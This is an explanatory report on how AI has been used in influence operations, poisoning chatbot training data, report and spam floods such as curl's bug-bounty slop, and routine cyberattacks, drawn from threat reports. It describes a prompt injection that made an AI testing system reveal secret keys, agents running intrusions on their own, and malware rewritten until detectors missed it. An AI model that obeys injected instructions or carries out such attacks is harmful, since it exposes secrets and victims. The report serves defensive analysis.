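None of the operations described above is a full swarm. The Iranian opposition network came close in some respects. It used a shared AI agent that kept long-term memory files, but human reviewers still had to approve the agent's work. The French network published near-copies within minutes, a pattern that detection systems look for. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that repeating a claim makes people more likely to think it true, and that many campaigns have pasted the same message repeatedly. A model could repeat the claim in different words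 each time, which would make the repetition harder to spot.

The best-studied influence operation run by humans is the Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 American election. It had a team of 400 people, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its content on the platform, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They blame this partly on the cost and slowness of human labor, which AI could remove. But if the campaign failed because it mostly reached people who already agreed with it, a cheaper AI version would fail in the same way unless its agents got into new communities.

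### Writing for chatbots

Some propaganda may be aimed at software rather than human readers. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation, publishes duplicate articles across hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are mainly meant to be collected by the software that gathers web pages for training language models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. If a model picks up a false story this way, a chatbot could repeat it to people who have never heard of the network. The operators would then reach people through the chatbot, much as the operator in Bangui did through a radio station.

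Low traffic is weak evidence of this plan, because an ordinary propaganda site that failed would have low traffic too. The duplication and poor design are slightly stronger evidence. But even proof that the network was meant to influence chatbots wouldn't show that the tactic works. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots about false claims that appear only on the network and equally plausible false claims that appear nowhere. If the chatbots accepted the network's claims more often, the articles were probably influencing them.

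The researchers would also need to know how often real people ask about those subjects. A network can most easily dominate the sources on topics that nobody else writes about, and few people may ask a chatbot about them. GTG-54002 raises a similar question because its operators designed their articles to improve the sites' standing with search engines, and counting likes on X wouldn't show whether that had worked.

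### Winning a conversation and getting one

Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive once it has someone's attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

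Compared with that control group, ordinary online workers moved people's ratings by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by about 13. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

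The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did about as well as debaters who had practiced against it.

This matters for covert operations because a fake person who types 300 polished words in under a second won't seem human for long. The operator may therefore have to give up most of the AI's advantage over a skilled human. But the AI would still be as persuasive as an elite debater and could hold thousands of conversations at once, each costing about a cent or less at the earlier illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

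All the participants had signed up to take part, whereas real operators struggle to get people to engage. Suppose a campaign messages a million strangers and one in a thousand stays for a full conversation. If AI moves each of those thousand people by 13 points, the average shift across the million is 0.013 points. An elite debater would achieve about 0.008 points, so a campaign with debater-level persuasion could have a larger effect than the AI by getting twice as many people to stay.

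The operators who did get long conversations started with people who had a reason to talk. Users of the dating apps were looking for a match, and the Iranian activist's contacts already knew him, but a stranger who sends political messages has neither advantage.

### What low engagement doesn't rule out

Outside investigators can see likes, shares and comments, but not the people who read a post without reacting. An account with no followers probably has few such readers, but a page that appears in search results could have far more readers than reactions.

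A large operation might also need only one success, since a single article could reach millions of people even if the average one has no readers. If each article had a one-in-5,000 chance of being picked up by a major outlet or politician, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one of 8,913 independent articles was picked up. The articles in GTG-54002 weren't independent, since they came from the same little-known sites, so the real chance was probably much lower.

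The published cases also leave out operations that run on open-weight models. According to OpenAI, Chinese operators emphasize these models in their own strategy. Operations that use them might be better or worse at finding an audience than the published ones.

Other operations are aimed at only a few people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations meant to go viral but has limits for other kinds. In GTG-84002, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The testimony would need to reach only a few diplomats, even if it got little attention online.

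Harassment only has to reach its target. The group behind the data-center comments also tried to produce insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", though ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. A network that sends someone 500 abusive replies may still be in Category One if nobody else likes or shares them, but the target may stop posting after seeing them.

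## What happens when AI text floods inboxes and review queues?

Large volumes of AI text can overwhelm reviewers even if it fools none of them, because someone still has to read each submission to find out that it is worthless. The reader's time is usually scarcer than the writer's.

Writing a plausible security report or journal article used to take hours of skilled work, which kept out most people who had nothing to say. That effort screened submissions for the reader, a bit like the way the absurd story in the "Nigerian" email screens replies for the sender. With a language model, the sender can skip most of the effort, but each submission still takes the reader as much work as before.

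### The arithmetic of checking

curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Anyone can send its security team a report of a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, describes what this cost the project he founded. The team had received about two reports a week that year, and about 5% of them had turned out to be genuine. Each report took up three or four of the team's seven members, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each.

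If three or four people spend an hour each, a report takes about 3.5 hours of work, or seven hours a week for two reports. Most of that time goes on reports that lead nowhere, so the more useful figure is

**checking time per genuine report = time per check ÷ share of reports that are genuine**

If 5% of reports are real, the team spends 70 hours for each real vulnerability it finds, compared with 23 hours at 15%, which is about the rate curl used to see. The time spent per real vulnerability can therefore triple without any increase in the number of reports.

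An increase in the number of reports causes a different problem, a backlog. Suppose each of the team's seven members has three hours a week for curl, which Stenberg says may be all that some of them have. Together they can check six reports a week, but Stenberg had just had a week with eight. If every week were like that, 104 reports would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait about four months. Genuine reports would wait as long as worthless ones, because the team can't tell them apart until somebody has checked them. The team could spend less time on each report, but then it would miss more of the real flaws.

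### How much spam does AI write?

For decades, email providers have received far more messages than people could check, so software does most of the checking. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the spam caught by such software is now written by AI, using hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that Barracuda, an email security company, detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

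No one can be certain from the text alone whether a person or a model wrote an email. But people almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so when a detector flags one of those as AI-written, it is a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of the old emails and 40% of the new ones, its usual error rate can't explain the difference. The researchers calibrated three detectors this way and also tested them on emails they had asked models to write.

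All three detectors showed a steady rise in AI-written messages after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one conservatively estimated that, by April 2025, models were writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages. The gap makes sense because spammers need text that still gets through after filters have seen a thousand similar messages, while a fraudster posing as a chief executive may need only a few lines for one person.

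These are shares, so they don't show that there was more spam. If AI text replaced older templates, the share could reach 51% while the total stayed flat. The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda caught, and those it missed might contain more AI text or less. The method assumes that people's own writing didn't change in ways that a detector would mistake for a model's.

According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than the human ones, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda thinks attackers are testing which wording works best, but rewording is weak evidence of that, because spammers would also reword messages just to stop filters from recognizing copies. Either way, the senders seem to have used AI to polish and vary familiar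 messages, which is a productivity gain.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

Filters can't yet do the same job for curl, because someone has to understand the code to know whether a reported flaw is real. From April 2019 the project also had a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports. Stenberg considered it a success for years. Before it ended, it paid researchers more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

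The team had previously confirmed more than 15% of reports, but it confirmed fewer than 5% in 2025. Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's reports as "AI slop", meaning text that looked like a security report but was obviously invented by a model. Roughly three-quarters were neither genuine vulnerabilities nor obvious slop, but he suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too. He also suggested that researchers might have found the easy flaws in the first five years, which would lower the confirmed share even without AI.

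AI produced some of the best reports as well as some of the worst. In one week of December 2025, two of the six new reports were plainly slop, according to Stenberg's weekly letter, but AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. A month later, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. Several described real bugs, but Stenberg wrote that none was a vulnerability and that checking them took "a good while".

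At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. The number of reports dropped substantially, but because both changes happened at once, nobody can say how much of the drop came from ending payments. The team found GitHub's reporting system inadequate and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without payments.

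Then the reports got much better, and there were far more of them. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all were produced with help from AI, and 15% to 16% described genuine vulnerabilities. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024.

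The table shows the estimated effect on workload. The weekly counts for 2024 and 2025 are calculated backward from the May figures, and the estimate assumes that every report takes 3.5 hours, as in the earlier example.

| | Reports per week | Confirmed | Hours of checking per week | Hours per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.6 | 15% | 6 | 23 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | 5% | 12 | 70 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15.5% | 25 | 23 |

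By this measure, checking reports was again as productive as before the slop, but the team had about four times as much checking to do. That figure understates the load, because a genuine vulnerability also needs a fix and a published warning. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on security reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The project closed its reporting form for all of July 2026 so the team could rest.

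Closing the form risked delaying the response to a serious flaw. On September 15, six weeks after it reopened, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have used it to run code on the machine of somebody uploading a file. Stenberg writes that the team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived on July 1, curl's volunteers wouldn't have looked at it for a month.

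Ending the payments may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain why so many good reports followed. Improved models are a more likely cause, especially since other projects saw the same change.

### Was it only curl?

For a while, curl's flood of reports was unusual. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters before curl's bounty ended, its reports rose sharply, while theirs mostly stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg thought money was a large part of curl's problem, but the comparison suggests that a bounty and easily generated AI text aren't enough to cause a flood. He doesn't know why curl was affected more.

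By April 2026 the flood of better reports had spread to other projects. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others were seeing it, people from more than two dozen projects said they were, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby. The poll was informal, and maintainers receiving many reports had more reason to answer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But Ruby was also in the earlier comparison, which suggests that its calm didn't last.

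Other queues differ in who does the checking. In a public consultation, officials can treat ten thousand identical letters as one argument. If a model words each letter differently, somebody has to work out that they make the same point. With product reviews, the job can fall on the shopper. If a kettle has 50 honest reviews and 200 written by a model, a shopper who reads ten at random will see about two honest ones. If the shopper distrusts all ten, the honest reviews are no longer much use.

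### Careless senders and malicious ones

Stenberg thought many of the people who sent slop to curl sincerely believed they were helping and had been taken in by AI marketing. Others probably hoped to earn a bounty without knowing whether their report was true. Someone who wanted to wear out the team or bury a real report under false ones could have sent the same text.

A report takes the same time to check whatever the sender's motive. In the formula for total harm, all of that time counts as harm to people who weren't deceived. The team also can't skip careless-looking reports, because a beginner with a chatbot may have found something serious.

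A sender's motive affects what will make them stop. Removing the bounty discourages people who want money but does little to deter those who think they are helping. A ban does little to deter either group if they can open new accounts the following week. Better tools might help careless reporters send useful reports, as seems to have happened at curl in 2026, but malicious senders could use the same tools to write false reports that take longer to disprove.

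### Can AI do the checking too?

Models may be able to read the reports as well as write them, and for email this looks promising. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), which reports the same click rates as the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a phishing detector. The model classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. That is impressive for a model that was already old by 2026, but 381 emails is a small sample for judging false alarms. Even if all of them had been legitimate, the true false-alarm rate could still have been almost 1%, which would lose nearly 100 of every 10,000 real messages.

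Judging a vulnerability report is harder, and two AI scans of curl show where models struggle. Someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first held back because it was so good at finding software flaws, ran the first scan and sent the curl team the results. The second scan came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects, and reached the team in November 2026.

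| | Listed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed by the team | Ordinary bugs | Not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The OSS Scanner reported a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but only five were vulnerabilities. The curl team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor vulnerability, which lowered that number somewhat. In one case the suggested fix would have introduced the flaw that the report warned about. The three false positives from Mythos concerned limitations that curl's documentation already explained. Stenberg finds that models, like human reporters, are bad at telling a vulnerability from a bug, which is the decision his team most needs help with.

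Even with an accurate checker, the team would still have to fix the problems. Some of the scanner's suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overly long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 problems had not yet been fixed when Stenberg described the results.

AI has helped most where it removes work before a report arrives. Over eight to ten months, AI scanning tools led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and nobody will need to report those flaws. AI reviewers also catch mistakes in new code after human reviewers have finished, though Stenberg says they aren't good enough to replace people. Reporters can now easily have a model write a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw. The team can then confirm that something goes wrong without writing the program itself, but it still has to judge whether the problem would ever matter to a real user.

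The number of reports might fall once the tools have found most of the existing flaws. Stenberg mentions the suggestion that reports will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and each published fix now prompts other people to run their own models to look for similar mistakes.

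So far, checking hasn't caught up with the reports. The curl release planned for October 14, 2026 was meant to fix 22 vulnerabilities, and from October 26 the project required people to report minor ones in public. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help the team assess and fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, and will sometimes have weeks to exploit a flaw before curl's users get the fix.

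## What has AI changed in routine cyberattacks?

AI agents have helped individuals and small groups break into more organizations at once, sometimes within hours and mostly by familiar methods. Breach and ransom figures don't yet show how much this has added to total harm.

Routine attacks get in through a stolen or easily guessed password, a phishing email, a known flaw that the victim hasn't yet patched, or an exposed service, such as an administrator's login page that anyone on the internet can open.

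Estimates of how common each route is vary by source. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensics firms and insurance brokers. In its data, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, through phishing in 16% and with stolen credentials in 13%. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that attackers got in through valid accounts without a second login check in 43.9% of its 2025 cases. Some of the exploited flaws weren't routine. According to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), attackers used 29% of the 2025 flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities before the flaws became public.

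AI can change an attack's speed, its breadth (how many targets it reaches) or its depth (how far it gets against each one).

### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Firewalls control the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. The attacker scanned for exposed login pages and tried common passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices.

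That is about 16 devices a day, which doesn't require AI, because ordinary software could guess passwords long before language models existed. AI mattered more after the attacker got in. Each firewall protected a different network, and its settings contained passwords and a description of that network. The attacker used at least two companies' models to write programs that sorted through those settings and mapped the networks. The models also wrote attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. AWS could read all this because the attacker had left it unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

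At several organizations, the attacker stole the complete database of employees' login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Criminals often disable these before a ransomware attack, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. AWS doesn't report that any ransomware attack followed.

The attacker mostly failed against better defenses. The models' commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures, usually because the victim had installed updates or closed off a service. The attacker then moved on to an easier target. AI therefore seems to have helped the attacker reach many more targets, but helped little in breaching well-defended ones.

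AWS concludes that an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The notes are good evidence that the attacker had limited skill. It is harder to judge how large a team AI replaced, because nobody ran the same campaign without AI. There were fewer victims than devices, because some organizations owned several.

### From a stolen key to a stolen database

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organizations in a month. Claude ran commands inside their networks and read stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

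Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 in its September 2026 report, worked on a larger scale. One French-speaking member used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys developers had left in their code. The working keys went to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. If one app in 10,000 had contained a working key, a hypothetical rate, the search would have found 180.

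The 1.8 million figure is little evidence of AI's effect, because the search used an existing tool that doesn't need a language model. AI helped more with the next step, which was working out where the valuable data is in the different system each key opens. The affiliates, who often didn't understand these systems themselves, gave agents a general goal, such as retrieving customer data, and let them explore the system, write programs and keep trying until they succeeded.

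Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate attack, the group used one developer's stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

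The attacks in these cases were fast and broad, though the breadth came partly from the choice of victim, since anyone who breaks into a supplier with 200 customers could reach all of them. The agents saved the attackers the labor of getting the data out, but people still set the goals and handled the extortion.

GTG-50020, the group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, reached that many by repeating an attack that had worked. It had previously targeted hotel-booking and financial companies, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. It then fed malicious instructions to an AI company's automated testing system, which revealed the secret keys it held. For later attacks, the operator set the scope for each target and agents probed it in parallel. Other agents retested anything that looked like a way in.

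The group attacked thirty companies. Anthropic doesn't report how many it breached, so the success rate is unknown. The method was less routine than stealing a password, because it works only on software that can take instructions in ordinary language.

A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, used AI agents to speed up the work of evading detection. The agents tested whether security products could detect the group's malicious programs, then rewrote and retested the programs until no product detected them. Detection normally slows attackers down because they have to replace any program defenders can recognize. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", replace their programs faster than defenders learn to recognize them.

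The spies targeted more than 20 organizations, far fewer than the criminals reached, but their intrusions were extensive. They copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and spent days taking apart the software of a drone's vision system. A person chose each target, and in several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

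Attackers have also used AI on flaws that weren't publicly known. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI, the first such case it had found. A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw before the software's maker has a fix. Several prominent criminals planned to use this one against many targets at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

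The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. It let anyone with a valid username and password skip the second login check. The criminals would still have needed stolen passwords, but adding this one step to an otherwise routine attack could have let them into several times as many systems. For example, if they had working passwords for 10,000 systems and 8,000 of those required a second check, the flaw would let them enter all 10,000 instead of 2,000.

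Google is highly confident that a model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit contained a lot of textbook-style explanation, very tidy formatting and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for help with the programming.

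Google also argues that language models are well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The programmer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that crash a program, but this program ran without crashing while applying the wrong rule. A model can detect the contradiction by reading the code, but so can a careful person, so there is some doubt about whether a model or a person found it first.

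In another case, Anthropic could see how its own model, Claude, was used. GTG-50029 was the French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign using stolen access. In spring 2026, this one person targeted European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist used Claude to write, test and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The exploit created an administrator account without a valid login and worked on at least four victims' sites. Anthropic's description does not make clear whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw.

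The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, sometimes without using a new flaw. On one campaign-management platform, an exposed search feature let AI agents copy about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, including national health identifiers. Anyone who visited it on the dark web could search by name for people connected to a political movement. AI deepened the attack after the break-in as well as before it, by helping one person turn stolen files into a tool that strangers could use against individuals.

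GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, used AI agents to automate the search for new software flaws. The agents examined the software inside network devices, guessed where it might be weak, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner listed in curl turned out to be ordinary bugs, so a count of possible vulnerabilities can overstate the number of real ones. But this group tested its exploits before counting them as successes, which removes many false alarms, and it confirmed several new flaws in a major security product this way. If such searches become cheap and reliable, criminals could also carry out large numbers of attacks that rely on new flaws.

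For now, attackers also use AI to analyze known software flaws in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze published vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. It thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

| Case | Speed | Breadth | Depth | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
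| Firewall attacker | About 16 devices a day | Over 600 devices | Little success against good defenses | When to give up and move on |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Hours per break-in | About 200 customers of one supplier | Full control of one victim's cloud systems | Goals and extortion |
| Attacks on AI companies | Four days | About thirty companies | Keys from one company, but no unreleased model | Targets and the scope of each attack |
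| Russian espionage group | Automatic rebuilding of malicious programs | More than 20 organizations | Whole mailboxes and drone technology | Each target |
| Google's zero-day case | Unknown | Mass attack planned, none confirmed | A way past the second login check | The plan and the partners |
| Hacktivist | Exploit written and debugged in one session | At least 14 of 42 targets | New flaw and a searchable database of people | Targets and publication |

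The most consistent change across these cases is that attackers reach more targets, but nobody measured how many they reached before using AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and attackers have long reused methods that worked.

### What 832 banned accounts did

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked beyond such unusual cases to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the sample leaves out some of the accounts banned in that period.

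They summarized each account's actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering every stage of an attack from researching the target to the final damage. The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malicious programs | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
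| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling defenses | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to build tools, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. The tools were mostly familiar. Verizon analyzed an overlapping set of Anthropic's accounts and found that the median technique in AI-assisted malware work already appeared in 55 known malicious programs.

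Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying those factors would give a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim. Under addition, that person still gets points, but as a result the score measures how worrying an account is and doesn't predict whether its attacks will succeed.

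The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. In the version of the analysis used in Verizon's report, fewer than 1% of 793 accounts were high or critical risk, according to Munera, so the change was mainly from low risk to medium. Activity inside networks also became more common. Searches for user accounts rose 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%.

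Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting work inside networks, more of the riskier accounts would have ended up in the sample even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

Their most interesting claim is that orchestration, rather than technical skill, separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Orchestration means setting up an agent to link the steps of an attack by itself. The clearest example is GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude ran the hacking tools itself and made decisions during the attack.

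The statistics support the negative part of this claim. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the risk score, skill's correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques is no better a guide. Using Claude through a chat window rather than a programming tool also made no clear difference.

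The positive half of the claim has less support. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for a model that plans and links the steps of an attack by itself, so the study couldn't count orchestration across all 832 accounts. The closest measure is movement through a network, and the 54 accounts that used AI for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But the score includes points for the model's contribution, so someone who lets Claude run an attack tends to score higher almost by definition.

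If the most skilled attackers are better at avoiding bans, skill may also look less important among banned accounts than it is among attackers in general. A stronger test would be to count the steps Claude took without human instructions in each case and check whether that number predicts how many organizations the attacker broke into.

### Are there more break-ins overall?

The best evidence comes from companies that investigate break-ins, because this question can't be answered from a developer's bans. The table compares their latest figures with the previous year's. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, reports the earlier breach count, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the earlier shares for flaws and credentials. The time to exploitation comes from Google's researchers, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access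 in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Measure | Source | Year before | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed breaches examined | Verizon | 12,195 | More than 22,000 |
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | Verizon | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with stolen credentials | Verizon | 22% | 13% |
| Median time to fully fix a critical flaw | Verizon | 32 days | 43 days |
| New serious flaws that attackers exploited | Rapid7 | 71 | 146 |
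| Average time from patch to exploitation | Google | −1 day | −7 days |
| Breaches involving ransomware | Verizon | 44% | 48% |
| Median ransom paid | Verizon | $150,000 | $139,875 |

Verizon's data stop in November 2025, before the firewall attacks and all the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, so the data can show at most the effect of earlier AI use.

The breach total counts only the cases that contributors supplied, and that number grows from year to year, so its near-doubling doesn't mean that crime doubled. A company can raise the total by supplying a large new set of records, even if break-ins haven't increased. Shares of the total depend less on how many cases are collected, but they can still change when the mix of contributors changes.

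The rise in attacks through software flaws looks more like something AI might have caused. Verizon says in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that AI is cutting attacks from months to hours. But its researchers attribute the rise more to organizations falling behind on patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

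Slow patching could give attackers many more ways in, even if they had become no faster or more skilled. The median organization had 50% more critical flaws to fix than a year earlier, and organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. By a rough calculation, an organization that used to have 100 such flaws and leave 62 open would now have 150 and leave 111 open, or 79% more.

AI could be part of the reason for the backlog, though. Verizon counts a flaw as critical if it is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited. If AI helped attackers exploit more flaws, the list would grow and defenders would fall further behind. The government has reacted to the faster attacks. Sophos (2026), another security company, reports that a June 2026 directive cut the mandatory patching deadline for the highest-risk flaws to three days.

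### Faster attacks without AI

The average time from a patch's release to exploitation was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security. It fell to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025. The figure is negative because attackers now begin, on average, before a patch exists. Anthropic first described criminals using agents to run whole break-ins only in 2025, so most of the fall came too early for agents to explain it.

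An average like this can also mislead, because a few long-running secret attacks can pull it down without any change in how fast criminals react to a new patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch for each comes out, and a tenth flaw 100 days before its patch. The average is about −7 days, even though defenders had three days to fix nine of the ten.

Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the government's list fell from 8.5 days to 5. Attackers may have become faster, or officials may have started adding flaws to the list sooner.

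Another speed-up is even larger, but better coordination between criminals can explain it without AI. Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and hand their access to other groups, which then steal data or install ransomware. The median hand-off took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Google reports that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the second group can start at once.

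This makes it harder to interpret claims like the one by Unit 42 (2026), the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, that AI has helped cut the time attacks take from days to hours. Its investigators have seen hundreds of cases and may well be right about some of them. But if they compare recent attacks with older ones, the difference will also reflect other changes, such as the faster hand-offs. A fairer comparison would be between attacks with and without clear signs of AI use, carried out in the same year by groups of similar size.

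### Ransoms and the cost of refusing to pay

Ransomware appears in a larger share of breaches than before, but 69% of its victims didn't pay, and the median payment fell by about 7%. Victims may have better backups and be more willing to refuse demands. Attackers may also be targeting smaller organizations, which makes sense when each attempt takes less effort. Comparing payments by victims of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

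Criminals' total income can rise even when the median payment falls. Their income depends on the number of victims, the share who pay and the average payment, and a few very large payments can raise the average while the median falls. In a hypothetical case, if the number of victims rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the share who pay falls from 40% to 30% and the average payment falls from $200,000 to $180,000, total income still rises from $80 million to $108 million.

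Ransom figures can also leave out most of an attack's cost. Munera cites Verizon's figure of £1.9 billion in damage from a 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for five weeks. That is well over 13,000 times the median ransom. One attack like this could add more to a yearly total of losses than thousands of small ones, so a large increase in routine break-ins might be hard to see in that total.

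Anthropic's cyber cases include few figures for attackers' income. Two of these are bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which one attacker claimed to have collected from companies they had also broken into and extorted.

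## Do the threat reports show only productivity gains?

The threat reports that AI developers published between October 2025 and September 2026 mostly describe known attacks carried out faster and more often. But Anthropic now argues that AI lets people with little skill run attacks that used to need a team. This may contradict the common claim that AI has made existing attackers more productive but hasn't led to novel attacks. It depends on what "novel" means, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't all used the word in the same way.

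### How the claim changed in a year

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In its latest cyber cases, it found "no evidence of new tactics" and no sign that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to fix their tools. OpenAI thought they mainly wanted "incremental efficiency".

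OpenAI judged novelty against publicly available information. It wrote that a Russian-speaking malware developer had got nothing from its models that wasn't available from several public sources. But a model that adds nothing to public knowledge can still let somebody do what they couldn't do before. Programming textbooks are public, for example, and most people who buy one still can't write working malware.

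A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". It had found five malicious programs with AI features.

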